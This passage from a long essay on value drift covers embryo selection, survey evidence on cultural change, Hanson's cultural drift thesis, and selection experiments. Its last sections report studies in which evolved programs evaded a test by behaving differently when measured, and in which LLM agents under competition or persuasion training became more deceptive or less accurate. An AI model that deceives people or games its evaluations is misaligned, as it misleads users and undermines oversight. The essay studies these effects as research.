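Here σ is the standard deviation of the trait, r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and k is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For five embryos k is 1.16, for ten it is 1.54, and for a hundred it is still only 2.51. The table gives the gain in standard deviations of the trait:

| Embryos | Score explains 1% of variation | 5% | 20% |
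|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.79 |

Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a hundred adds less to the expected gain than increasing the share of variation the score explains from 5 to 20 per cent. Ehud Karavani and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), and estimated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points. They also found that in most of the large families they studied, the adult child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

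Actual gains may be smaller. Some embryos fail to implant. Many polygenic scores also predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, because the scores partly reflect the homes that parents provide. Scores also tend to work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original studies' mostly European participants.

Heritable editing would let parents give a child gene variants that neither of them carries. In *Heritable polygenic editing* (2025), Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce the risk of diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and schizophrenia. They thought such editing might become feasible within three decades. It would require accurate edits at many sites and knowledge of which variants cause each disease.

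Editing values would be harder. In the Icelandic data, the strongest single variant explained only 0.10 per cent of the variation in education. If a variant of that strength occurs on half of all chromosomes, each copy shifts education by about 0.045 standard deviations, so adding one copy at each of ten such sites would shift it by 0.45 standard deviations. This figure is optimistic because the other variants were weaker. Geneticists know even less about variants that affect generosity or honesty, and a variant that increased either trait might reduce something else that parents wanted.

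American companies such as Orchid and Nucleus Genomics were already selling polygenic reports on embryos in 2025, and Nucleus included an IQ prediction. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. Rules on editing are stricter. Since late 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the first births of gene-edited children, and a Chinese court later imprisoned him. A San Francisco start-up called Preventive nevertheless raised about $30 million in 2025 to research heritable editing.

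### Happier people or better people

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, David Pearce (2012) argues that genetic choice could end suffering. He expects parents to choose embryos partly for a cheerful temperament, since few would want a depressed child. Each generation would have a higher baseline mood than the last. Later, people would edit their own genes until unpleasant experience became physically impossible. They would still feel better at some times than at others, so feelings could guide behaviour without pain.

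Selection today may be pushing slightly the other way. Hugh-Jones and Edwards found that Americans with higher scores for depressive symptoms and neuroticism tended to have more children, though the estimates were uncertain. Embryo screening could easily outweigh an effect that small among the couples who used it. Removing suffering entirely would be harder. Pearce himself describes mice that learned faster after researchers gave them extra copies of a gene, but also became more sensitive to pain. He suggests correcting this with a second gene, and admits that such complications multiply. Trials in people would take decades, and he expects heritable changes to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

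Even if it worked, better moods would not determine what people cared about. A permanently cheerful person might love her friends as much as anyone does now, or might be indifferent when one of them died. People who judge the future only by conscious welfare could accept either outcome, but the difference would matter to someone who thinks grief is part of love.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu fear that people will destroy themselves if their powers grow and their motives stay the same. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality suits small groups with simple technology. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel less responsible for harm they cause together with many others. Technology now allows a few people to kill millions. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral education may be too slow, and that scientists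 should look for biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. In 2008 they argued that moral enhancement should be obligatory if it is safe and effective. Pearce prefers to leave genetic choices to individuals, but he largely shares their diagnosis. He considers preserving human nature in its present form the greatest threat to the future of sentient life.

There is some evidence that genes affect fairness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Björn Wallace and colleagues reported in 2007 that genes accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in the offers Swedish twins would refuse. But people can refuse an unfair offer out of spite as well as a sense of justice, and nobody has shown that a genetic change would reliably make people morally better. The philosopher John Harris objected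 that moral enhancement might remove the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value.

Screening would also do little about the few people Persson and Savulescu fear most. If willingness to commit mass murder follows a bell curve and one person in a million lies beyond some dangerous threshold, there are 8,000 such people in a population of 8 billion. If every couple in the world chose the best of five embryos using a score that explained 1 per cent of the variation, the number would fall only to about 5,300. Most couples would need fertility treatment to do this, and one remaining person with a sufficiently powerful weapon could still commit mass murder.

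### Whether parents would be in control

Pearce calls parental choice "a novel kind of selection pressure", which is accurate if we mean selection among embryos rather than among couples. Each couple controls only its own choice, but how the population changes depends on the combined choices of all couples.

Surveys suggest that most parents would start with health. When Rémy Furrer and colleagues asked American adults about embryo screening in 2024, about three-quarters approved of it for physical diseases, but only about a third for behavioural traits. Approval could grow if parents saw others gain an advantage. In a 2023 survey by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 38 per cent said they would probably use screening to improve a child's chance of attending a highly ranked college. Parents may be less willing to select for kindness. In a 2008 study by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey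 Goodwin, young people were much more reluctant to take a pill that enhanced kindness or empathy than one that enhanced memory, because they saw kindness and empathy as more fundamental to who they were.

Parents who choose for competitive success may get a result none of them wants. If every couple selects a slightly more ambitious child to give it an edge at school, no child gains an edge, but the next generation is more ambitious and perhaps less content. This would be value drift even though parents chose every embryo deliberately. Conversely, a couple who want to live in a more generous society might leave it to other parents to select for generosity, because they worry that people would exploit their own child.

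Control also depends on how many parents use screening. If screening adds 2.5 IQ points per child, parents would have to use it for about a quarter of births to cancel the loss of 0.6 points per generation that Hugh-Jones and Edwards guessed. IVF accounts for only a few per cent of American births. Most values have no useful score to select on, so even universal screening would have little effect on them.

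Selection would also continue among the parents. Suppose half the population screens its embryos and averages 1.5 children per couple, while the other half refuses and averages 2.5. If children follow their parents' practice, the screeners' descendants make up only 7 per cent of the population after five generations, whatever traits they have chosen. The screeners could select children who will want large families, but they would then be choosing a trait that selection already favours. A government could instead impose one criterion on everyone. That would give it much of the control that parents lack and bring back the small group of designers that Lewis feared.

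## Cultural change: how fast values move and what moves them

Genes change too slowly to have much effect on what a society values within one lifetime. People also learn values from one another, and learned values can change much faster. Surveys that have repeated the same questions for decades show that some values have changed quickly and others have changed little.

### Wealth and self-expression

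The World Values Survey has put similar questions to samples of adults around the world since 1981. Respondents rate how far actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes can be justified, from never to always. They also choose from a list the qualities, such as obedience or responsibility, that they think are especially important for children to learn at home. By 2022, after seven rounds or "waves", the survey had reached about 450,000 people in 105 countries. Each wave uses a new sample of people, so the survey can track a country's values over time but not a person's.

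*Cultural values and digital gap* describes a map on which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel placed countries along two scales. One runs from traditional values, centred on religion, family and homeland, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and personal choice. Inglehart and Welzel argued that people who grow up poor and unsafe tend to put security and group loyalty first, while people who grow up with enough to live on can care more about freedom. Economic growth should then move a society towards self-expression as new generations grow up.

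Welzel also built an index of "emancipative values", which measures support for individual freedom over obedience. According to *Cultures and Persons*, he found these values rising in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that the rise continued in the sixth wave, which ended in 2014.

It is harder to show that wealth caused the rise. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* describes a rival theory in which ethnocentrism and strong religious customs had to weaken before economies could grow. Welzel compared 49 countries and concluded that wealth and emancipative values each increase the other. But many of these countries were missing from the early survey waves, and he filled the gaps by assuming their values had changed at the same rate before their first survey as after it. This assumption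 makes it hard to tell whether wealth or values changed first.

If Inglehart and Welzel are right, the shift away from survival values depends on conditions that could end. Hanson expected competition among uploads to push wages down to subsistence. On Inglehart and Welzel's theory, people raised in such an economy might return to survival values, even if nobody edited their minds and selection had no time to act.

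### Countries growing apart

If wealth changes every society's values in the same way, countries' values should become more alike as the poorer ones catch up. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this with answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in more than one survey wave between 1981 and 2022. The spread between countries' average answers grew for 27 of the 40 values they examined. It grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children.

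Between the first survey in each country and the latest figures, for example, the share of people who called obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Values also diverged between countries that grew rich at the same pace. Income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. The average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. The share of people who named responsibility as an important quality in a child rose from 19 to 52 per cent in Hong Kong but fell slightly in Canada. Jackson and Medvedev found that wealth was associated with unusual values in Europe but not in Asia or Africa. Values became more similar among neighbouring countries while diverging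 across the world.

A widening gap can be an early stage of convergence. If two countries follow the same path from 10 per cent acceptance of divorce to 80 per cent, but one starts thirty years later, the gap between them will widen and then close. A survey that ends before the gap starts to close will show divergence. Canada and Hong Kong could fit this pattern, since both became more accepting of homosexuality. Pakistan and Australia don't fit it on obedience, because they moved in opposite directions.

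The divergence has also slowed. In 33 countries surveyed in each decade from the 1990s to the 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, dated 2024–2026, should help show whether the gap is starting to close. Jackson and Medvedev warn that the trend may be specific to the decades after decolonisation and the Cold War, and that a different set of 40 questions might give a different result.

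### How often people change their minds

A country's average values can change because its people change their minds or because new people replace them. To tell these apart, researchers need to interview the same people repeatedly. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used the General Social Survey, a long-running American study that interviewed some groups three times over four years.

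The test compares how well people's first and second answers predict their third. If people really change their minds, the second answer should be the better predictor. If they have a settled view and sometimes answer differently because of their mood or a slip, the two should predict the third equally well.

For example, 2,259 people said on three occasions whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion, and 257 of them gave different answers the first two times. If all these changes were temporary, about half of the 257, or 129, should have repeated their second answer the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 as the evidence of lasting change. The number of people who really changed their minds could be about twice that, since half of them would already be included in the expected 129, but it would still be under 2 per cent of the sample.

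Of the 183 attitudes and behaviours tested, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and most of the rest showed very little. Some views, such as whether most people can be trusted, were still changing in people under 30 but not in older people. Lasting changes were more common when something outside the person supported them. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there who expect to see her next week, and someone who switches party may have to change a public registration.

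Four years is a short time in which to detect changes in people's values. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) drew on six much longer studies and argued that adults can still change after major life events, although early experience has lasting effects. A person might therefore keep the same values for most of her life but revise several after a divorce or a move abroad.

### How Americans came to accept homosexuality

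Attitudes to gay people were the most striking exception in Kiley and Vaisey's results, with signs of lasting change on all six questions about gay rights. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld also describes the change in opinion on same-sex marriage as unusually fast, since most core attitudes in America are stable. The share of Americans who told the General Social Survey that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018.

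Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, divided this rise into the part due to people changing their minds and the part due to generational replacement. They estimated that acceptance among people born in the same year rose by 0.60 percentage points a year, or about 27 points over 45 years. Within any one survey, acceptance was 0.42 points higher for each later year of birth. The average person surveyed in 2018 was born about 41 years after the average person surveyed in 1973, so generational replacement added about 17 points. Changed minds thus account for 58 per cent of the rise and generational replacement for 37 per cent. The rest is left over because the method fits straight lines to trends that were not straight.

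The balance varied greatly over time:

| Period | Total change in points | From changed minds | From generational replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Before 1991, opinion looked almost static because newer generations were more accepting while people became less accepting over time, and the two changes cancelled out. After 1991, both changes made opinion more accepting. The method can't separate the effects of growing older from the effects of the times, so some of the change the table attributes to generations may be due to age. The effect of generational replacement shrank by almost half when Kranjac and Wagmiller controlled for education, religious attendance, politics and several other characteristics, so much of it came from changes in these characteristics among Americans. Downey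 (2023) found that the decline in religious affiliation explained only a modest part of the overall shift.

Nearly all of this change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. People revised what they had learned, or young adults adopted different views from their parents. Neither required people with accepting views to have more children than others.

The trend has since reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 per cent in 2001 to 71 per cent in 2022, then fell to 64 per cent a year later and 62 per cent in May 2026. Among Republicans it fell by 21 points from 2022, to 35 per cent. Generational replacement added only about half a point a year between 2002 and 2018, so it could not have caused a seven-point fall in one year. Either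 many people changed their answers or the surveys reached a different mix of people. Good Faith Media's *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues* reports that between 2022 and 2026 approval also fell for having a baby outside marriage, from 70 to 58 per cent, and for gambling, from 70 to 57 per cent.

We cannot tell from these figures whether the long rise was a reflective improvement or value drift, and the same is true of the recent fall. A woman who rethought what she had been taught after a colleague came out would have given the interviewer the same new answer as a woman who had noticed that her friends now disapproved of her old opinion. Kranjac and Wagmiller point to more contact with openly gay people, a public debate that moved from religion to civil rights, and the legalisation of same-sex marriage, but they don't claim to have shown which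 caused the change.

How fast values change also depends on how long people live and how they learn. Generational replacement happens because old people die and young people grow up among different influences. A society of uploads who never died would lose most of this source of change unless it kept making new minds. A company that replaced its AI system every few months could give every copy new dispositions in a day. We can learn little about how fast values would change in either case from surveys of people whose views mostly settle by age 30.

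### Values that have hardly moved

Americans have argued about abortion for as long as they have about homosexuality, but opinion on abortion has changed much less. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* finds minimal differences between generations. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and more conservative again in the early 2000s, then slowly became more liberal. It was most favourable to abortion rights in 2022, after fifty years of moving back and forth. The importance people attached to meaningful work also barely changed in the General Social Survey's early decades.

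Some values also vary little from place to place. In a 2019 study, the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours and being brave. They found 962 cases in which people judged the behaviour, and in 961 of them people judged it good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a sign of strength.

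Societies that all admire loyalty to relatives can still disagree about how much of it an official may show when hiring. Values this general are compatible with the changes that surveys record. Two people who argue about gay marriage, for example, may both be appealing to fairness or the good of the family. These general values are probably the most likely to survive further cultural change among humans. But the people in all 60 societies had similar brains and long childhoods in someone else's care, so their agreement is much weaker evidence about minds without such brains or childhoods.

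### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Hanson thinks the changes of the past two centuries are more dangerous than they look. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he sums up his view as "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". He uses "cultural drift" to mean change in a culture's norms that selection is too weak to correct.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a 2024 talk by Hanson, starts with his claim that selection between species matters more for adaptation than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures. One person can easily try a new recipe, but trying a new norm about when to marry is harder because others may disapprove. Such norms change for everyone together, so bad ones disappear mainly when a whole culture fails or copies a more successful one.

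In the past, famine and war often destroyed small cultures whose norms served them badly. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single dominant culture shared by the world's elites. Wealth, health and peace now mean that cultures rarely die, so selection between them is weak. Technology keeps changing which norms would work best, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. As a result, norms can drift far from those that would help a culture survive.

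A simple model shows how these causes reinforce one another. Suppose that in each generation selection moves a norm a fifth of the way toward the setting that would serve the culture best, and new ideas then move it in a random direction by a typical step of one unit. The norm's typical distance from the best setting settles at about 1.7 units. If selection moves the norm only a fiftieth of the way, that distance rises to about 5 units. If the random steps also double, it rises to about 10.

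The survey evidence only partly supports the first step of Hanson's argument. Jackson and Medvedev found national values spreading apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single world culture. Hanson can reply that he means elites, whom the survey doesn't study separately, and that neighbouring countries have become more alike. Selection also has far fewer cultures to act on among a few dozen large nations than it had among thousands of villages, however much the nations differ. But the survey began in 1981, long after most of the peasant cultures had gone, so it can't measure that loss.

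Some values change quickly, as American opinion on homosexuality did, but the evidence on abortion and from Kiley and Vaisey's interviews suggests that this is not typical. The changes have also tended to go in one direction, with emancipative values rising in almost every country Welzel studied. Hanson proposes an explanation for this in *Staying Like Foragers* (2026). He argues that farming forced people to accept hierarchy and tradition, and that now that they are rich and safe, they are returning to the more equal and talkative ways of their foraging ancestors, which come more naturally. He credits Inglehart and Welzel, among others, with related ideas.

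To test this, Hanson asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each change. Of the changes they could classify, 37 per cent were towards forager ways between 1400 and 1726, 59 and 65 per cent in the next two centuries, and 89 per cent in the last period. This is weak evidence because the models both chose and classified the changes, as Modis did with his milestones, and they may have learned the theory from the books and posts that promote it. If Hanson is right, though, this is an odd kind of loss, because modern values are partly a return to old human dispositions that farming suppressed and wealth restored.

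Whether selection has become weak depends on what counts as success. Countries still copy richer and more powerful ones, and migrants move to them. If Welzel is right that emancipative values help economies grow, this kind of selection may favour the same norms that Hanson considers maladaptive. Hanson accepts that competition between businesses still constrains much of what people do. He worries about norms that markets don't control and that people are strongly pressured to share.

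### Falling birth rates as the test case

Hanson's main example is fertility, which has fallen too low in most rich countries for the population to replace itself. He thinks a culture that doesn't replace its members is plainly maladaptive, and that differences in birth rates are the main form of selection still acting on cultures. Some insular religious groups, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), still have large families. In *Staying Like Foragers* he writes that our civilisation will probably fall and that descendants of groups like these may build the ones that replace it.

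A reader of Hanson's blog objected that fertility in rich countries has been falling for only two generations, after a baby boom, and that the prediction about the Amish is a naive extrapolation. The first point is not quite right, because the baby boom interrupted a decline that had begun in many countries in the nineteenth century. The second is stronger. The Amish number about 400,000 and have been doubling roughly every twenty years. At that rate they would outnumber today's American population in about two centuries, but only if ten generations of young people kept having large families and stayed in the community. Fertility is inherited imperfectly, which limits this prediction as it does the genetic ones.

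The causes of low fertility are also unclear. Hong Kong is much less accepting of homosexuality than Canada, yet it has a lower birth rate. Birth rates have fallen together in countries whose values are moving apart, which suggests that a common cause such as schooling, city life or contraception matters more than any change in attitudes to personal freedom. Hanson could answer that these countries share other norms that matter more for births, such as studying and building a career in one's twenties. The survey questions on tolerance and obedience don't show whether this is true.

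*The problem with Robin Hanson's cultural drift* (2025), from a blog on memetics, the study of ideas as things that copy themselves, suggests instead that low fertility may come from cultural "symbionts", ideas and habits that spread by using time and energy people might otherwise have spent on children. For example, a teacher with no children can pass on her outlook to hundreds of pupils. If this is right, selection on culture is strong, but it favours whatever spreads best between minds, whether or not the people who adopt it have children. Norms would then have changed more because such ideas took hold than because of drift, and having more small cultures might not help if the same ideas could spread through all of them.

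In a September 2026 post, Hanson summed up his view as "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift". He has also become more interested in remedies. In *Staying Like Foragers* he proposes betting markets to predict the consequences of policies, so that governments could act on the predictions. He also wants large societies to treat as sacred a goal they could not achieve if their civilisation collapsed, or smaller societies to aim directly at their own long-term survival. He calls these "big asks". They are a form of directed change, since people would choose the criterion by which their culture succeeded.

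Readers of Hanson's blog have disagreed about what he is trying to save. One thought he wanted to keep as many modern values as possible without dying out, and cited his polls asking which ones people would be most willing to give up. Another doubted this, and thought the key question was whether our present values are better than the ones competition would produce. Knowing which values are more adaptive isn't enough to settle which are better. If sending girls to school turned out to be one reason for low birth rates, many people would keep the schools and look for another way to make having children easier.

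## Selection experiments on molecules, animals and AI systems

In a selection experiment, researchers set the criterion for success, so they can see whether the population changes in the way they rewarded and what else changes with it. With cultures and family lines, they have to infer the criterion from the survivors because nobody chose it. The side effects matter most for human values, because anyone who sets a criterion for future minds will probably reward something easy to measure, such as output, and hope that kindness or curiosity survives alongside it.

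### When only copying speed counts

In the 1960s the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let the genes of a virus called Qβ evolve in test tubes, away from the bacteria it normally infects. They mixed the virus's RNA with raw material and the enzyme that copies it. Once the enzyme had made many copies, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube and started again. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, they did this 74 times.

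Molecules that the enzyme copied faster made up a larger share of each sample. Even a variant that gained only 10 per cent on the others between transfers could go from one molecule in a thousand to more than half the population in 74 rounds.

Shorter molecules take less time to copy, so the RNA shrank. By the end it had lost all three of its original genes but kept the stretch that the enzyme recognises. It multiplied 15 times as fast as its ancestor, according to the review *Protein engineering*. More than 85 per cent of the sequence disappeared. *Viruses and Evolution* gives a fall from 4,217 nucleotides (the letters of RNA) to 218, while *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 3,300 to 470, possibly because they describe different experiments in the series.

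The lost genes included the instructions for the virus's coat, which it needs outside the laboratory. In the tube, these genes only slowed copying. When Spiegelman's group added a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying, the RNA gained three mutations over 25 transfers and came to resist the chemical better than the original did.

Sotala compared minds stripped of human values to this RNA, but the comparison holds only for a world as simple as the test tube. The experimenters supplied the raw material and the enzyme, and *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* notes that the RNA never replicated itself. Workers in a competitive economy would have to find customers, learn new skills and judge whom to trust, so selection could preserve much more of a mind than it did of a virus. But it would preserve those abilities because they were profitable,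 and Spiegelman's result gives no reason to expect that enjoyment would be profitable too.

### Hens selected by the cage

A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs may be choosing bullies. Hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay well partly because she bullies her neighbours. Suppose a bully lays ten more eggs a year than average, and each of her eight cage-mates lays two fewer because of her. A breeder who compares individual hens will choose her, although her cage produces six fewer eggs than it would without the bullying. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that standard breeding methods assumed that animals had no such effects on one another.

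In an experiment reported in 1996, the geneticist William Muir compared cages instead. He housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected each family according to how the group performed. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that deaths fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be pecked.

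Muir wanted hens to survive as well as lay, and dead hens lay no eggs, so a measure of a cage's success already included much of the harm its hens did to one another. Peace in the cages was therefore not entirely a by-product. Researchers have had similar results with other species and traits. In experiments on flour beetles, selecting among groups increased or decreased population size as intended, while selecting among individuals failed. The same was true of leaf area in thale cress.

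Muir could make group selection work because he controlled the cages. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* states that selection among groups is most effective when the groups are small, consist of close relatives and rarely exchange members, and when survivors of a failed group cannot breed elsewhere. Companies and countries are very different. People change employers, and when a firm goes bankrupt, its staff take their habits to the next one. Muir's criterion also did not select for gentleness towards birds in other cages. A family that lived peacefully at home but attacked outsiders would have scored just as well, which is a serious limitation if the groups are states.

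### Foxes selected for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His team tested how young foxes reacted to people and bred from the friendliest. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some foxes wagged their tails, and some had white spots, floppy ears or curly tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. Tame foxes also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. Other researchers later selected wild-caught rats for tameness and again saw changes in behaviour and body chemistry that they had not selected for.

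This made the foxes a famous example of selection on a disposition changing the whole animal. In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues argued that people had overstated the result, because Belyaev did not start with wild animals. His foxes descended from animals on Canadian fur farms. *Being a Dog* describes a farmed population already selected for docility for more than 50 generations. *Fear and Foxes* traces part of the ancestry to Prince Edward Island, where farmers had foxes that could breed in captivity and had beautiful fur. It also calls the evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a shared set of traits that come with tameness, problematic.

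A later study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, supports the critique. It compared wild foxes, farmed foxes not selected for tameness, and Belyaev's tame line. The two farmed groups differed less from each other than either did from the wild foxes, so much of the change in skull shape probably came before 1959, though the samples were small. The title of another paper, *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, gives a rival explanation for the traits that domestic animals share.

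The critique does not undermine the main result, that the foxes became much friendlier to people. Selection can therefore change a social disposition in a mammal within a few decades, though the experiment is much weaker evidence about which other traits will change with it. The experiment also required a breeder who knew what trait he wanted, could recognise it in a young fox and decided which animals had offspring.

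### Programs that met the criterion and missed the point

Recognising the right trait is often the hard part of selection. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolving programs behaved in ways they hadn't intended. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move quickly over the ground, hoping to see them crawl or run. Some became tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted. He fixed this by letting each creature fall before he began to measure.

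Charles Ofria tried to study evolution in a population of self-copying programs without any selection for faster copying. Whenever a program mutated, his software measured its copying speed in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its ancestor. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. Ofria then used the same kind of random inputs in the test as in the ordinary environment. After a pause, speeds rose again, because programs now used the random inputs to speed up only some of the time. Those that happened to be slow during the test survived and could copy themselves quickly afterwards.

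Ofria's rule deleted the fast copiers it could detect and left the rest, so the population came to consist of fast copiers it couldn't detect, even though the programs had no awareness of being tested. An institution that penalised agents for having the wrong values could produce the same result without any agent planning to deceive it. The stories don't show how common this is, since researchers remember and share the surprising cases, but they show that it can happen to experts who control every detail of the world they are studying.

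### Markets of language models

A language model's behavior can evolve without any change to the model itself. This can happen if successful copies of the model pass on their advice or their system prompts, which are standing instructions for how a copy should behave.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had models play a giving game. Each agent started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, one member of a random pair decided how much to give up, and the other received twice that amount. Giving made the group richer and the giver poorer, but agents saw information about a recipient's reputation, so generosity could benefit the giver later. The half of the agents with the most units survived, and new agents devised their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude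 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those built on Gemini 1.5. The selection rule was the same for all three, so the outcome depended on the models' dispositions.

Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change was due to selection. Some models may tend to make a strategy more generous each time they rewrite it, regardless of which agents survive. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by adding a population in which survival was random.

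Each of their markets had twenty agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried a calculation with five-digit numbers, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and earned 100 units of currency for submitting an answer, right or wrong. Agents that ran out of money left the market. Each replacement received a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

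One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to get four out of five right to break even. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for every token (a short piece of text) that an agent produced, so an agent lost money if it used more than 100 tokens. The table gives averages over ten runs:

| Rule | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
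|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random survival | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody rewarded wrong answers. The model is better at these problems when it writes out its working, so agents that used fewer tokens also made more mistakes. Prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" spread, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from the same founder. The agents could not have planned this, because they never learned the payment rule, had no memory and received no feedback.

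Accuracy also rose in the control, the random population, although with only ten runs the rise could be due to chance. If the rise was real, the rewording of prompts accounts for about half of the gain in the market with fines. In the terms of the Price equation, transmission and selection both raised accuracy in that market, but they had opposite effects in the market that charged for tokens, where the effect of selection was larger.

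The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues is a clear demonstration on a very small scale. It used one model and one type of problem, and the agents never traded or communicated. A customer who checked the answers would also have stopped paying for them. The result is more worrying for work that customers can't easily check, such as advice, and for any value that takes effort to act on.

### Training a model to win

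A company can also retrain the model itself on whatever wins customers. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and twenty people simulated by another language model said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in one variant, on the audience's reasons too. They always instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts.

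The trained models usually won more often. To check that this was not peculiar to simulated people, El and Zou showed product descriptions to human volunteers, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. Some kinds of bad behaviour also became more common. The table gives the percentage of messages that showed each kind, before and after training with the audience's reasons:

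| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Unsupported figures in speeches | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |
| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |

El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute ones. They report a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, which means about 27 misleading pitches out of 1,024 instead of 23. They define disinformation as any figure that was not in the source, so it would include a post that changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. With a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar facts instead of a life story, misrepresentation and populism rose again, but on average unsupported figures in speeches did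 not increase and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that training a model to persuade can make it less honest, but weaker evidence that the effect is usually large.

Later work suggests that the starting model and the rules of the market both affect how much agents deceive. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying and colleagues, 2026), agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reviewing their results. They came to misrepresent their abilities more and won more contracts. But their deception rate was above 84 per cent before any rewriting, so competition strengthened a tendency they already had. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put sellers under financial pressure in simulated online markets. In markets where sellers' claims carried a warrant as well as affecting their reputation, deception fell almost to zero under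 rising fees or heavy debt, but during a price war it was about as common as in markets that relied on reputation alone.

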